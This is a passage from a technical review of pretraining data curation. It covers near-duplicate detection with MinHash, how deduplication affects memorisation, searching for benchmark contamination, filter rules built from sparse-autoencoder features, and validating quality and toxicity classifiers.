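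A neural model that Silcock and colleagues had trained on similar articles scored 91.5. The gap between neural models and MinHash may be smaller on unfamiliar text. In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) tuned MinHash better and reached 78.3 on the same test, while their own general-purpose neural model scored 83.1. They also noticed that many of the matches labeled false looked like true duplicates, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

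MinHash does better on cleaner text. The CORE benchmark has 100,000 scholarly articles, of which a quarter are exact duplicates, a quarter are near-duplicates and half are neither. Zhang and colleagues ran their version of MinHash on the titles and abstracts, and it had a precision of 0.929 and a recall of 0.902 on the duplicates. If it caught all the exact copies, it found only about 80% of the near-duplicates. Its precision would be lower in a corpus where duplicates are rarer.

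A developer without a labelled benchmark can run two different methods and label cases where they disagree. Silcock and colleagues did this with 13 million news articles from C4, a filtered web crawl. MinHash, with ten-word chunks and a threshold of 0.8, found 30,844 clusters of duplicates, and a neural model found 323,913. In a sample of 50 clusters that only the neural model found, 20% were wrong, compared with 44% of the sampled clusters that only MinHash found. Most of the clusters that only the neural model found were therefore real duplicates that MinHash had missed. The comparison cannot reveal duplicates that both methods miss.

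### Misses that no threshold reveals

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) presents a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918 in which some works appear twice, once as a clean transcription in modernised spelling and once as a machine-read scan in the old spelling. A reader would recognise the two versions as the same work at once, but they share few five-word chunks. If each word has a 10% chance of being different, only 59% of the chunks match (0.9^5) and the similarity is 0.42. Kocur's setting of 8 bands of 8 would find such a pair less than 1% of the time. If 20% of the words differ, the similarity is 0.20 and the chance of finding the pair is about one in 60,000.

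Sampling pairs just below the threshold of 0.8 would not find this missed match, because its score is far below that. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would mistakenly match many different books. Kocur's program removed only 418 of 298,102 documents, and Kocur describes the amount of duplication it found as a lower bound.

Matching by whole-document similarity can also miss partial copies. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated text often covers only part of a document. Two 1,000-word articles that share a 500-word passage have a similarity of about 0.33, and with 14 bands of 8 they match 0.2% of the time. A containment test is better at detecting partial copies because it measures the share of one document's chunks that appears anywhere in the other. After deduplication, Kocur ran such a test on 2,944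 documents meant for evaluation and found that 180 of them had at least half their text in the training data.

The way to find such misses is to use evidence from outside the text. Library catalogues list editions by author and title, journals often link to preprints, and two crawls may have visited the same web address. A developer can also plant altered copies and count how many the program finds. Zhang and colleagues altered Wikipedia texts in 41 languages, changing up to a quarter of the words and characters and up to a quarter of the sentences and paragraphs, then searched for the originals. MinHash ranked the right original first for 54% of the texts overall but only 17% in Chinese, probably because Chinese has no spaces between words. Their own model managed 98% overall. (This is harder than ordinary deduplication because only the single best match counts, and MinHash had only ten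 hash functions here.)

### What deduplication does to the trained model

Katherine Lee and colleagues made an early case for deduplication in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, first released in 2021. They found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

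Near-duplicates that a deduplication program misses still contribute to memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) put ten copies of an invented 100-token passage into each of 100 books, fine-tuned a model on the books, and measured how well a test could tell those passages from similar ones the model had never seen. The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one. Replacing 4 tokens in each copy lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing 32 still left it at 0.68. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined also have a variant that differs by no more than 4 tokens. A later version of this work, described in Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), found that copies with 10% of the text changed kept 60–80% of the effect on memorisation.

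Larger models may be affected by even looser duplicates, such as translations. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the changes that different documents would make to a model's parameters in training. In weak models, the changes from a text and its translation were no more similar in direction than those from two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were much more similar. A translation that is harmless repetition for a small model may therefore act more like an exact copy for a large one, so whether a pair should be labeled as duplicates may depend on the model.

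Removing more duplicates does not always improve a model's general ability. Penedo and colleagues expected deduplicating across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots to work better than deduplicating each snapshot separately. They tested this with paired models of 1.71 billion parameters, two for each version of the data. Deduplicating across snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of them scored hardly better than models trained on data with no deduplication. Deduplicating within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores.

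To find out why, they took a 2013 snapshot from which the global procedure had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The global procedure had started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so it kept only the 2013 pages that did not recur later, and these contained more advertisements and keyword lists. Deduplication could therefore have damaged the corpus even if the program had judged every pair correctly.

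Alrashed and Orabona used this pattern to select text. For each of three languages, they combined several web corpora and kept only documents that appeared in at least two of the corpora. The Arabic selection gave a benchmark score of 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the best single corpus.

The FineWeb experiment may still understate the harm done by the copies it left in. Its models trained on samples of 350 billion tokens from the full 20 trillion. A page with one copy in each of 96 snapshots would appear fewer than two times on average in such a sample, but a developer who trains on the full dataset would use all 96 copies.

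Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much that kind of repetition harms a model. They reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied the number of repeats. The damage was greatest at intermediate counts, around 155 repeats for a model with 344 million parameters and 1,400 for one with 34 million. At its worst count, the larger model did only as well as a model trained without repetition with 67% of the compute. Extrapolating their trend to a model the size of FineWeb's would put the worst count near 32. That is a rough guess, since the model is five times larger than any they trained, but it suggests that missing a few clusters of moderate size could matter more than missing many pairs.

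The choice of threshold seems to matter less. Tokpanov and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of their corpus deduplicated at 40% and 80% thresholds. The model trained on the 40% version did slightly better overall, but not on every benchmark.

These results suggest that developers should separate finding duplicates from deciding how often the model should see a text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) built a German academic corpus by reducing 786 million texts to 111 million unique ones, but recorded how often each had appeared. *K2-V2* (2025) describes removing near-duplicates from the whole corpus and then repeating selected text. Developers who separate these steps can later correct how often the model sees a text without searching the corpus for duplicates again.

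### Removing benchmark questions

Developers also search training data for the questions they will use to test the model. This is the same matching problem, except that each pair consists of a benchmark question and a training document. A false match removes one document, while a miss can inflate the model's score, so most projects use a strict rule. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), for example, counts a document as contaminated if it shares any run of 13 words with a test question.

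Such rules produce some false matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports documents that share text with a question but are unrelated to it. To limit such matches, *MixtureVitae* (2025) excludes from matching standard exam instructions and any run of words that also appears in the benchmark's own training questions.

Few documents match. A search of about 62 million documents in *FLUX* (2026) flagged 243, and the highest rate in any part of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) data, checked against 208 benchmarks, was 0.026%. A low rate is reassuring only if the search would have found most of the leaks. Changing the tenth word of a 20-word question breaks every 13-word match but leaves five of the thirteen 8-word runs intact. Shorter runs therefore help with small edits, but neither length catches a thorough paraphrase or a translation. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges this, while *FLUX* calls its training data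 contamination-free, which its method cannot establish.

Retraining tests have the same limit. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether leaked questions explained the benefit of its data-selection method by removing every row that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark (0.13% of the total) and training new models. The benefit remained, which rules out verbatim leaks as the explanation but not paraphrased ones.

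Silcock and colleagues looked for duplicates between a news-based reading-comprehension benchmark and the news articles in C4. MinHash found 2, and their neural model found 519. In a sample of 50 of the neural model's matches, about 3% were false. GPT-3, whose training data included the C4 articles, did substantially better on the questions with near-duplicates than on the others.

A more thorough search also looks for paraphrases. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes looking first for exact copies and shared 8-grams, then for training texts close in meaning to a benchmark question. To estimate what a search misses, a developer can paraphrase and translate a few hundred benchmark questions, insert them into ordinary web pages, and count how many the search finds.

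## Validating rules built from sparse features

A blocklist can miss a paraphrase because it looks for particular words. A rule built from sparse features should in principle do better, because it uses a language model's representation of the text, and two wordings of one idea ought to have similar representations. The builder can also write such a rule without labelling documents, and can read it because each feature has a short description. These advantages depend on the quality of the features, and most of the evidence about them comes from sorting prompts and chat messages, not pretraining corpora.

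### How to build a rule

The builder has to choose the latents, decide how strongly each must activate, and combine the activations over tokens or whole documents. Rathi and Radford used a public SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. One language model described each latent, and another classified the descriptions as medical or not. The researchers discarded latents whose descriptions scored below 0.9 on an automatic quality test, which left the 600 medical latents mentioned earlier.

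Some of the 600 latents are very general, such as "references to health and medical information", while others cover research on a single drug. The general ones also activate on biochemistry, which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. This is one reason the rule flags a token only when at least two latents are strongly active on it.

This invented example applies the rule to one sentence. A latent is strongly active if its activation is at least four standard deviations above its mean.

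| Token | Medical latents strongly active | Medical latents active at all | Flagged at first | Flagged after spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| nurse | 1 | 3 | no | yes |
| inserted | 0 | 2 | no | yes |
| the | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| catheter | 3 | 6 | yes | yes |
| before | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Only "catheter" passes the main test. The label then spreads backwards one token at a time until it reaches a token with no active medical latent.

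Four standard deviations sounds strict, but the effect depends on how often a latent is active. Suppose a latent has activation a on a share p of all tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is pa and its standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)), so:

cut-off = a × (p + 4√(p(1 − p)))

If p is 0.1%, the cut-off is 0.13a, so the latent counts as strongly active at about an eighth of its usual strength. The cut-off rises to 0.58a if p is 2%, and above about 6% it exceeds a, so the latent never counts as strongly active. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on a corpus with more medical text would therefore change the rule, even with the same 600 latents. Rathi and Radford chose their settings mostly by inspection.

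The spreading step is much looser because any activation above zero is enough. If each of the 600 latents were weakly active on 0.2% of ordinary tokens, independently of the others, at least one would be active on 70% of ordinary tokens. Each flagged span would then extend about two extra tokens at each end. Adding more latents to the list makes the spans extend further.

Using token labels to filter whole documents requires another cut-off. Rathi and Radford's final token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so removing every document with a flagged token would delete most of the corpus. Removing only documents with more than a tenth of their tokens flagged would still delete 37%. Their separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and the sparse-feature rule labelled only half of the tokens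 in those documents as medical. They avoided the need for a document cut-off by filtering individual tokens.

### From the rule to a cheaper classifier

Rathi and Radford ruled out running the SAE over the whole corpus because it would take too much compute. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about six. Running the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model over the corpus would therefore take about 18 billion operations per token, while training their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, took about 11 billion. Labelling would have taken more compute than training even if they had stopped Gemma at layer 31. For a developer training a 100-billion-parameter model, the same labelling would add only about 3%. Compute is mostly not an obstacle at that scale, but the researchers' doubts about the accuracy of SAE classifiers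 would still apply.

They instead used the rule to label a sample and trained linear probes on 8.2 million of its tokens, half of them medical. The best probes use the activations of two small language models, one processing the text left to right and the other right to left. Context on both sides of a word helps show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. The table gives F1 on held-out data from the training mixture and on web text alone.

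| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, web text |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small model trained on educational web pages | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair of models reading in opposite directions | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with more medical papers in training | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair (113 million parameters) | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Largest pair (224 million parameters) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

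Both columns measure agreement with the sparse-feature rule, not with human readers. The final classifier disagrees with the rule on about 11% of tokens, and it may be right in some of these cases. Rathi and Radford expected that a good classifier would not match the rule's labels perfectly, and hoped it would learn the general pattern and ignore the noise. But an F1 of 0.894 can't show whether this happened, because a classifier that copied all the rule's mistakes would score 1.

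Having both columns is useful even though, as noted earlier, the web column isn't a test on an unseen source. Adding medical papers raised F1 on the validation data and lowered it on web text. Both changes are tiny, but a developer with only the validation column would have counted the extra papers as an improvement.

A further experiment suggests that the sparse features may not have been essential. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained probes on those labels. These probes matched the rule's token labels almost as well as probes trained on the rule's labels, even though the test favoured the latter. The researchers suggest this approach for subjects where available SAEs have too few relevant latents.

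Rathi and Radford filtered their training corpus with a classifier distilled from their sparse-feature rule, so the trained models' results are only indirect evidence about the rule. They also used the rule to remove unrelated tokens from the text on which they measured the models' losses, so the rule's errors could appear in both the training data and the test text. Their test on medical exam questions avoids this problem. None of the other studies in this section pretrained a model on a corpus filtered by a sparse-feature rule.

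### Wrong descriptions

A rule that selects latents by their descriptions inherits the descriptions' mistakes. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 200 random latents from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B and their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. For 155 of the latents, the texts that activated them most strongly had no clear pattern in common. Another 22 had a clear pattern but an inaccurate description. The remaining 23 (11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%) had both a clear pattern and an accurate description.

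This doesn't mean that about 530 of Rathi and Radford's 600 latents were unsound. Meng and colleagues sampled latents at random from one layer of a much wider SAE, which had 262,000 latents. Rathi and Radford used only latents with medical descriptions and high scores on the automatic test, which should have removed many bad ones. But they don't report how many of the 600 descriptions a human reader would accept.

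Mistakes in descriptions can cause both kinds of filtering error. The rule may flag harmless text because a latent described as medical activates on something else, or miss medical text because the builder never selected a medical latent with some other description. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

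Language models can do some of the checking. Meng and colleagues used one to judge whether each latent's examples shared a specific pattern and whether the latent's description fitted at least 87.5% of them. They inspected 50 of the latents that passed and found them generally sound. But the examples were the texts that activated each latent most strongly. Rathi and Radford's spreading step also counts the weakest activations, so anyone using that step should also read texts that activate the latent only weakly.

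### Latents that miss relevant text

A latent may fail to activate on some texts even when they closely resemble the texts that do activate it and the description of those texts is accurate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gathered 15 texts that activated each latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the share that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. They left descriptions out of the procedure so that a bad description could not lower the score.

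In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts written by a language model, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

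Most of these latents were fairly reliable, and a rule with several overlapping latents can tolerate some misses. Suppose each relevant latent activates on 87% of suitable text, independently of the others, and the rule needs two. If a subject has only two relevant latents, both must activate, and the rule catches 76% of the text. With three it catches 95%, and with five 99.9%, so relying on only two is risky. These figures are optimistic because real misses are probably correlated, and because Rathi and Radford required strong activations, while Tian and colleagues counted any activation.

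Feature absorption is one known cause of such misses. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a general mathematics latent may fail to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead. A rule built from only the general latent would then miss algebra. Including the specific latents should help, provided their descriptions make them easy to find.

A latent can also miss a concept when the text is in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent that detects mentions of living rooms. As a classifier of English sentences it had an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then measured its activation on the phrase "living room" in English and 15 other languages. It was most active on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one.

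Tian and colleagues excluded latents that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These criteria removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAE. A filter for weapons-related text would probably depend on some of the rare latents they excluded, because the subject is rare.

### Instability under paraphrase

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents that activate on a text stay active when it is reworded. They studied TopK SAEs, which score every latent and keep only the k highest. Their main setting was an SAE with 12,288 latents on the small model GPT-2, with k set to 128. Latents that were active at least half the time stayed active in 96% of paraphrases, while latents active between 0.5% and 5% of the time did so in only 59%. On a larger set of texts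 not used to develop the method, the figure for these rarer latents was 47%.

Rare latents seem to drop out because they compete for the 128 places. One ranked 128th on the original text and 155th on the paraphrase, so it dropped out. Latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it did so 0.6% of the time. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the SAE better at rebuilding the model's activations but lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497.

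Huang and colleagues found that the number of latents in the SAE made little difference by itself, whereas Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs had less sensitive latents. The two studies also disagree about the number of active latents, with Tian and colleagues finding higher average sensitivity in SAEs that had more of them. The difference may be because Tian and colleagues averaged over latents of all frequencies that survived their exclusions, and their largest SAEs were of a different type. Either way, a builder can't judge an SAE's reliability from its size and sparsity.

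The paraphrase figures may not apply directly to Rathi and Radford's rule. Their SAE gives each latent its own fixed threshold, so one latent can't displace another from the active set. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text, while the rule works token by token. A paraphrase could still push a latent's activation below the four-standard-deviation cut-off, though, and the averages again leave out the rarest latents. If the target class makes up 0.1% of a corpus, a latent that activates only on target text is rarer than any that Huang and colleagues included.

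Results also varied by model. In similar tests, rare latents had a sensitivity of 0.65 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.93 on a small Qwen model. Huang and colleagues designed a training method to fix the problem. It raised sensitivity on the held-back texts from 0.467 to 0.555 for GPT-2 but did not help for Gemma.

### Do sparse features transfer better than linear probes?

If latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them might ignore accidental patterns in its training data and work better on unfamiliar text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary 2024 note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found some support for this. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful requests related to biological weapons from harmless ones, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded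 in base64. On these prompts, the AUC was 0.96 with SAE latents and 0.90 with raw activations. On human-written prompts the latents had no advantage, and with the larger of two language models the raw activations did slightly better.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on 113 classification tasks. They examined whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who could already choose among five ordinary methods. Adding them slightly lowered average performance when training data were plentiful, and gave no meaningful gain when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. On eight tasks with changed test data, such as translated text or altered names, ordinary probes generally transferred better.

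Kantamneni and colleagues also questioned Anthropic's baseline. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each latent across a prompt and did the same for each raw activation. Taking the maximum suits latents, because each is meant to have a separate meaning, but it does not suit individual raw activations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on 60 tasks, SAE probes that used this method beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. The weak baseline may account for part of Anthropic's result, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this without Anthropic's data.

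Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on different datasets where requests were disguised in ways not seen in training. Linear probes on raw activations were nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes that used several SAE latents did almost as well on data similar to the training set but transferred less well, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers also found that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost some of the relevant information.

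*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports the opposite. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, needed to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the training data were synthetic, but the final test used real messages in English and Japanese. SAE probes lost much less recall on the real messages than probes on raw activations. But a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found exact matches equally well and partial matches better.

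| Study | What the classifier labels | Change from training to test | Main comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Whole prompts | Translation and encoding; human-written prompts | Raw activations, highest value over the prompt | Better on translated and encoded prompts, no advantage on human-written ones |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Short texts on 113 subjects | Translation, altered names and other changes, on eight tasks | Logistic regression on raw activations | Usually worse |
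| Smith and colleagues | Whole prompts | New datasets and disguises | Linear probe on raw activations | Worse |
| Goodfire | Tokens within messages | Synthetic to real messages | Tree-based and attention probes on raw activations; fine-tuned model | Better than the other probes, but no better than the fine-tuned model |

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger change in the data, a smaller SAE, token-level labels and the Japanese text. On the training distribution, its SAE probes had no advantage in English alone. The choice of classifier may also matter, because Goodfire's main probe on raw activations used decision trees, which split on one number at a time and so may have the same weakness as Anthropic's baseline. However, Goodfire's attention probes, which don't have this weakness, also transferred less well than its SAE probes.

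Overall, the evidence favours starting with a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested far more tasks than anyone else, and Goodfire's fine-tuned model shows that Goodfire's task didn't require sparse features. But that task is the closest of the four to token-level filtering, so Goodfire's result is a good reason to test both methods when the labels are synthetic.

In all four experiments, an algorithm fitted a classifier to labelled examples, whereas Rathi and Radford selected latents by their descriptions. In a comment on the DeepMind post, the researcher Sam Marks argued that simply restricting a probe to a few latents is a poor test of interpretability, and that a fair test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which to include. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three tasks, with a language model ranking eight latents by relevance.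 On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change in data had lowered it.

All four studies classify prompts, messages or short texts, not pretraining corpora. A classifier with a high AUC on prompts may still be useless for a rare target. If scores for target and non-target text were normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier with an AUC of 0.96 would catch only about 27% of the target class at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and one with an AUC of 0.90 would catch 10%. Sparse features would bring a large relative gain, but neither classifier would be an adequate filter.

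### Finding false cues in the labels

Sparse features have been more clearly useful for finding faults in labelled data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent strongly shifted their classifier towards predicting that a prompt was harmless. The latent activated on instructions about the format of academic papers, such as length and heading style, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active in 10–15% of the prompts, and most of its activity was on harmless prompts.

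Removing the latent and retraining the classifier lowered its performance on most of the synthetic datasets but did not change its performance on human-written prompts. A developer with only synthetic test sets would therefore have seen the removal as a mistake.

Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in one of the latents that best separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones. It seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before training any probes, which probably helped the linear probes in the comparison too. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with one, and the human texts more often ended with a space.

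An ordinary probe can also find such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it was most active, and found the same punctuation problem. But an SAE separates the differences into individual latents, many of which already have descriptions. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE needn't come from the model the final classifier is built on, since the fault is in the data. A developer can therefore use a public SAE to inspect synthetic labels and then train a different kind of filter.

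### A protocol for testing a rule

1. Choose the latents and cut-offs on one source. For each latent, read texts that activate it strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and correct the description if necessary. Search for missing latents as well, by listing those that are much more active on known target text than on hard negatives, whatever their descriptions say.

2. Freeze the rule. The record should include the exact language model, SAE and layer, the list of latents, each cut-off as a plain number, the spreading rule, and the share of flagged tokens that removes a document. Standard deviations recomputed on each new source would change the rule.

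3. Measure errors on other sources, for the whole rule and for each latent. One labelled set can serve for all the latents, because a single pass through the model records every activation. For each latent, count how often it activates on non-target text and how often it fails to activate on text that fits its description. Then remove latents one at a time and see how the rule's recall and false-positive rate change. A latent that misses half its subject does little harm if others cover the same text. Checking 20 flagged passages for each of 600 latents would mean reading 12,000 passages, so it makes sense to start with the latents that cause the most removals.

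4. Paraphrase and translate both target and non-target passages, check that the meaning has survived, and run the frozen rule on them. The most important number is how often the rule's final decision changes. Individual latents can drop out without changing it, and a paraphrase can also turn a harmless passage into a false positive.

5. Train a linear probe on the same labels, using activations from the same layer of the same model. Choose its threshold on the original source so that its false-positive rate there equals the rule's, then compare recall and false-positive rates on the other sources. Both methods should use the same way of combining tokens, and the probe should also get a version that learns which tokens matter. If the rule came from descriptions alone, its builder will need to label some text for this step. A few hundred documents may be enough to train a useful probe, but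 more would be needed to compare the two at very low false-positive rates.

If the probe does as well as the rule on the other sources, it is the better choice for the corpus, since it doesn't need the SAE. The builder can still use the latents to look for false cues in the labels. If the rule does better, the builder can distil it into a small classifier, as Rathi and Radford did. That classifier needs its own test against labels that did not come from the rule.

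## Judging quality and toxicity filters when labels are disputed

Annotators who disagree about a document's quality often lack a clear definition to consult, unlike two biologists who disagree about whether a paper belongs in the target class. Li and colleagues asked their annotators whether each document would be useful for training. The instructions mentioned the benchmarks the model would face, everyday requests such as writing a letter, and whether the text contained anything harmful. Three people judged each of 499 documents and were unanimous on 281. Their average agreement was 71%. If they all used the label "good" at similar rates, kappa can't have been higher than about 0.42.

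*Judging Quality Across Languages* reports a majority agreement of 78.5% on its six-point scale. It describes its annotators as consistent because the highest and lowest scores for a document seldom differed by more than two points. Somewhat under 40% of the documents had a gap of two points or more. That may be good enough for ranking, but a filter needs a cut-off, and even a one-point disagreement can decide whether a document is kept.

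Toxicity is no easier to define than quality. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, say they have no ground truth for either, and use "toxic" only to mean that a document triggered an automatic classifier. Different classifiers flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran three of them on the same sentences from Common Crawl. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Jigsaw, flagged 459 sentences, a tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a fastText model flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText model flagged, or about 950. Therefore, 64% of the fastText model's flags are false positives if profanity-check's labels are treated as correct, and 56% of profanity-check's flags are false positives if the fastText model's labels are.

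A false-positive rate for a quality or toxicity filter means little unless the developer says whose labels were used to calculate it. Reporting the rate for each annotator or group of annotators is also better than relying on a majority vote, which hides disagreement.

### How developers train a quality classifier

The older method uses a reference corpus. The developer picks some trusted text, such as Wikipedia or books, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from random web pages. The filter then keeps the pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gives the score that a perfect classifier of this kind would assign to a document x:

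score = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of x in the reference corpus and p_web(x) is its probability in the crawl. Only their ratio affects the ranking. Suppose biographies make up 10% of the reference corpus and 5% of the crawl, while mathematical proofs make up 1% and 0.1%. A classifier whose only input was the category would give biographies a score of 0.67 and proofs 0.91, although the reference corpus contains ten times as many biographies as proofs.

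The newer method uses scores from a language model. In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025), Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 500,000 documents for medical value on a five-point scale. A document gets its first point for containing any medical information, its third for being coherent and accurate, and its fifth for outstanding clarity and depth. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Developers can also combine the methods. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a fastText classifier whose examples of good text include highly rated web pages, instruction data and textbook-style material. The paper's working hypothesis is that text that improves a language model should also make good examples for a classifier.

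With either method, a test on held-out labels from the same reference corpus or rater is circular, as described earlier.

### Good text, or text like the reference

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) is an early test of what a reference-based filter selects. Gao trained a fastText classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, from unfiltered Common Crawl. At six levels of strictness, the filter discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text from each level. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell.

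To find out why, Gao trained a second classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText, and used it to estimate how much of each training set resembled books. This share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to drop even earlier. If the filter selected good writing in general, the share resembling books should have risen, since junk pages look nothing like books. Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy for quality to stop tracking quality once someone optimises hard for the proxy.

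The second classifier could only label text as "book" or "OpenWebText", so text that became more like OpenWebText would almost automatically look less like books. The result is therefore good evidence that the filter selected text that resembled its reference, but weaker evidence about how many real books it removed.

Li and colleagues later compared reference corpora. They trained fastText classifiers on different sets of good examples, kept the 10% of documents that each one scored highest, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on those documents. On their main set of benchmarks, a score of 0 is equivalent to random guessing and 100 is perfect.

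| Reference text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Instruction examples and Reddit posts that explain things simply | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

Wikipedia was a worse reference than Reddit, although most people would call Wikipedia better written. The choice of reference changed the score by 6.3 points, while loosening the best filter from the top 10% to the top 20% changed it by 2.3. A developer with a limited number of training runs should probably use more of them to compare references than to adjust the cut-off.

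*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first released in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) complicates Gao's account. The paper trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered to different degrees, then tested how well they predicted the reference text itself. Stricter filtering generally raised benchmark scores, but with most references, the models' predictions of the reference text improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the references, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

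The researchers attribute this to the ratio in the formula. They sorted one reference corpus into ten groups by the classifier's score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at the bottom one. A strict filter therefore favours text like the part of the reference that least resembles the web. That part was also closest to the benchmark questions, which would explain the higher scores.

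In another experiment, they built a large reference set from the top 20% of a crawl. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the same set as the reference for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of that filter's ranking reached 53.8%. So the filter did more than make up for a shortage of reference text.

They also tested whether the classifier's score measures quality in a stricter sense. If it did, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict low-scoring text at least as well as a model trained on low-scoring text. This mostly held when they created bad text by scrambling the tokens in some documents, but not for text ranked by the classifier. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

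Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings respond to style too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers meant to find educational text. Rewriting raised the mean score by 0.30 points with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, from 1.19 to 1.49, and by just over 0.4 points with each of two classifiers from the NemoCurator collection.

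With a cut-off of 3, each classifier let through roughly 5–7% of the rewritten pages after rejecting the originals. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score also rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

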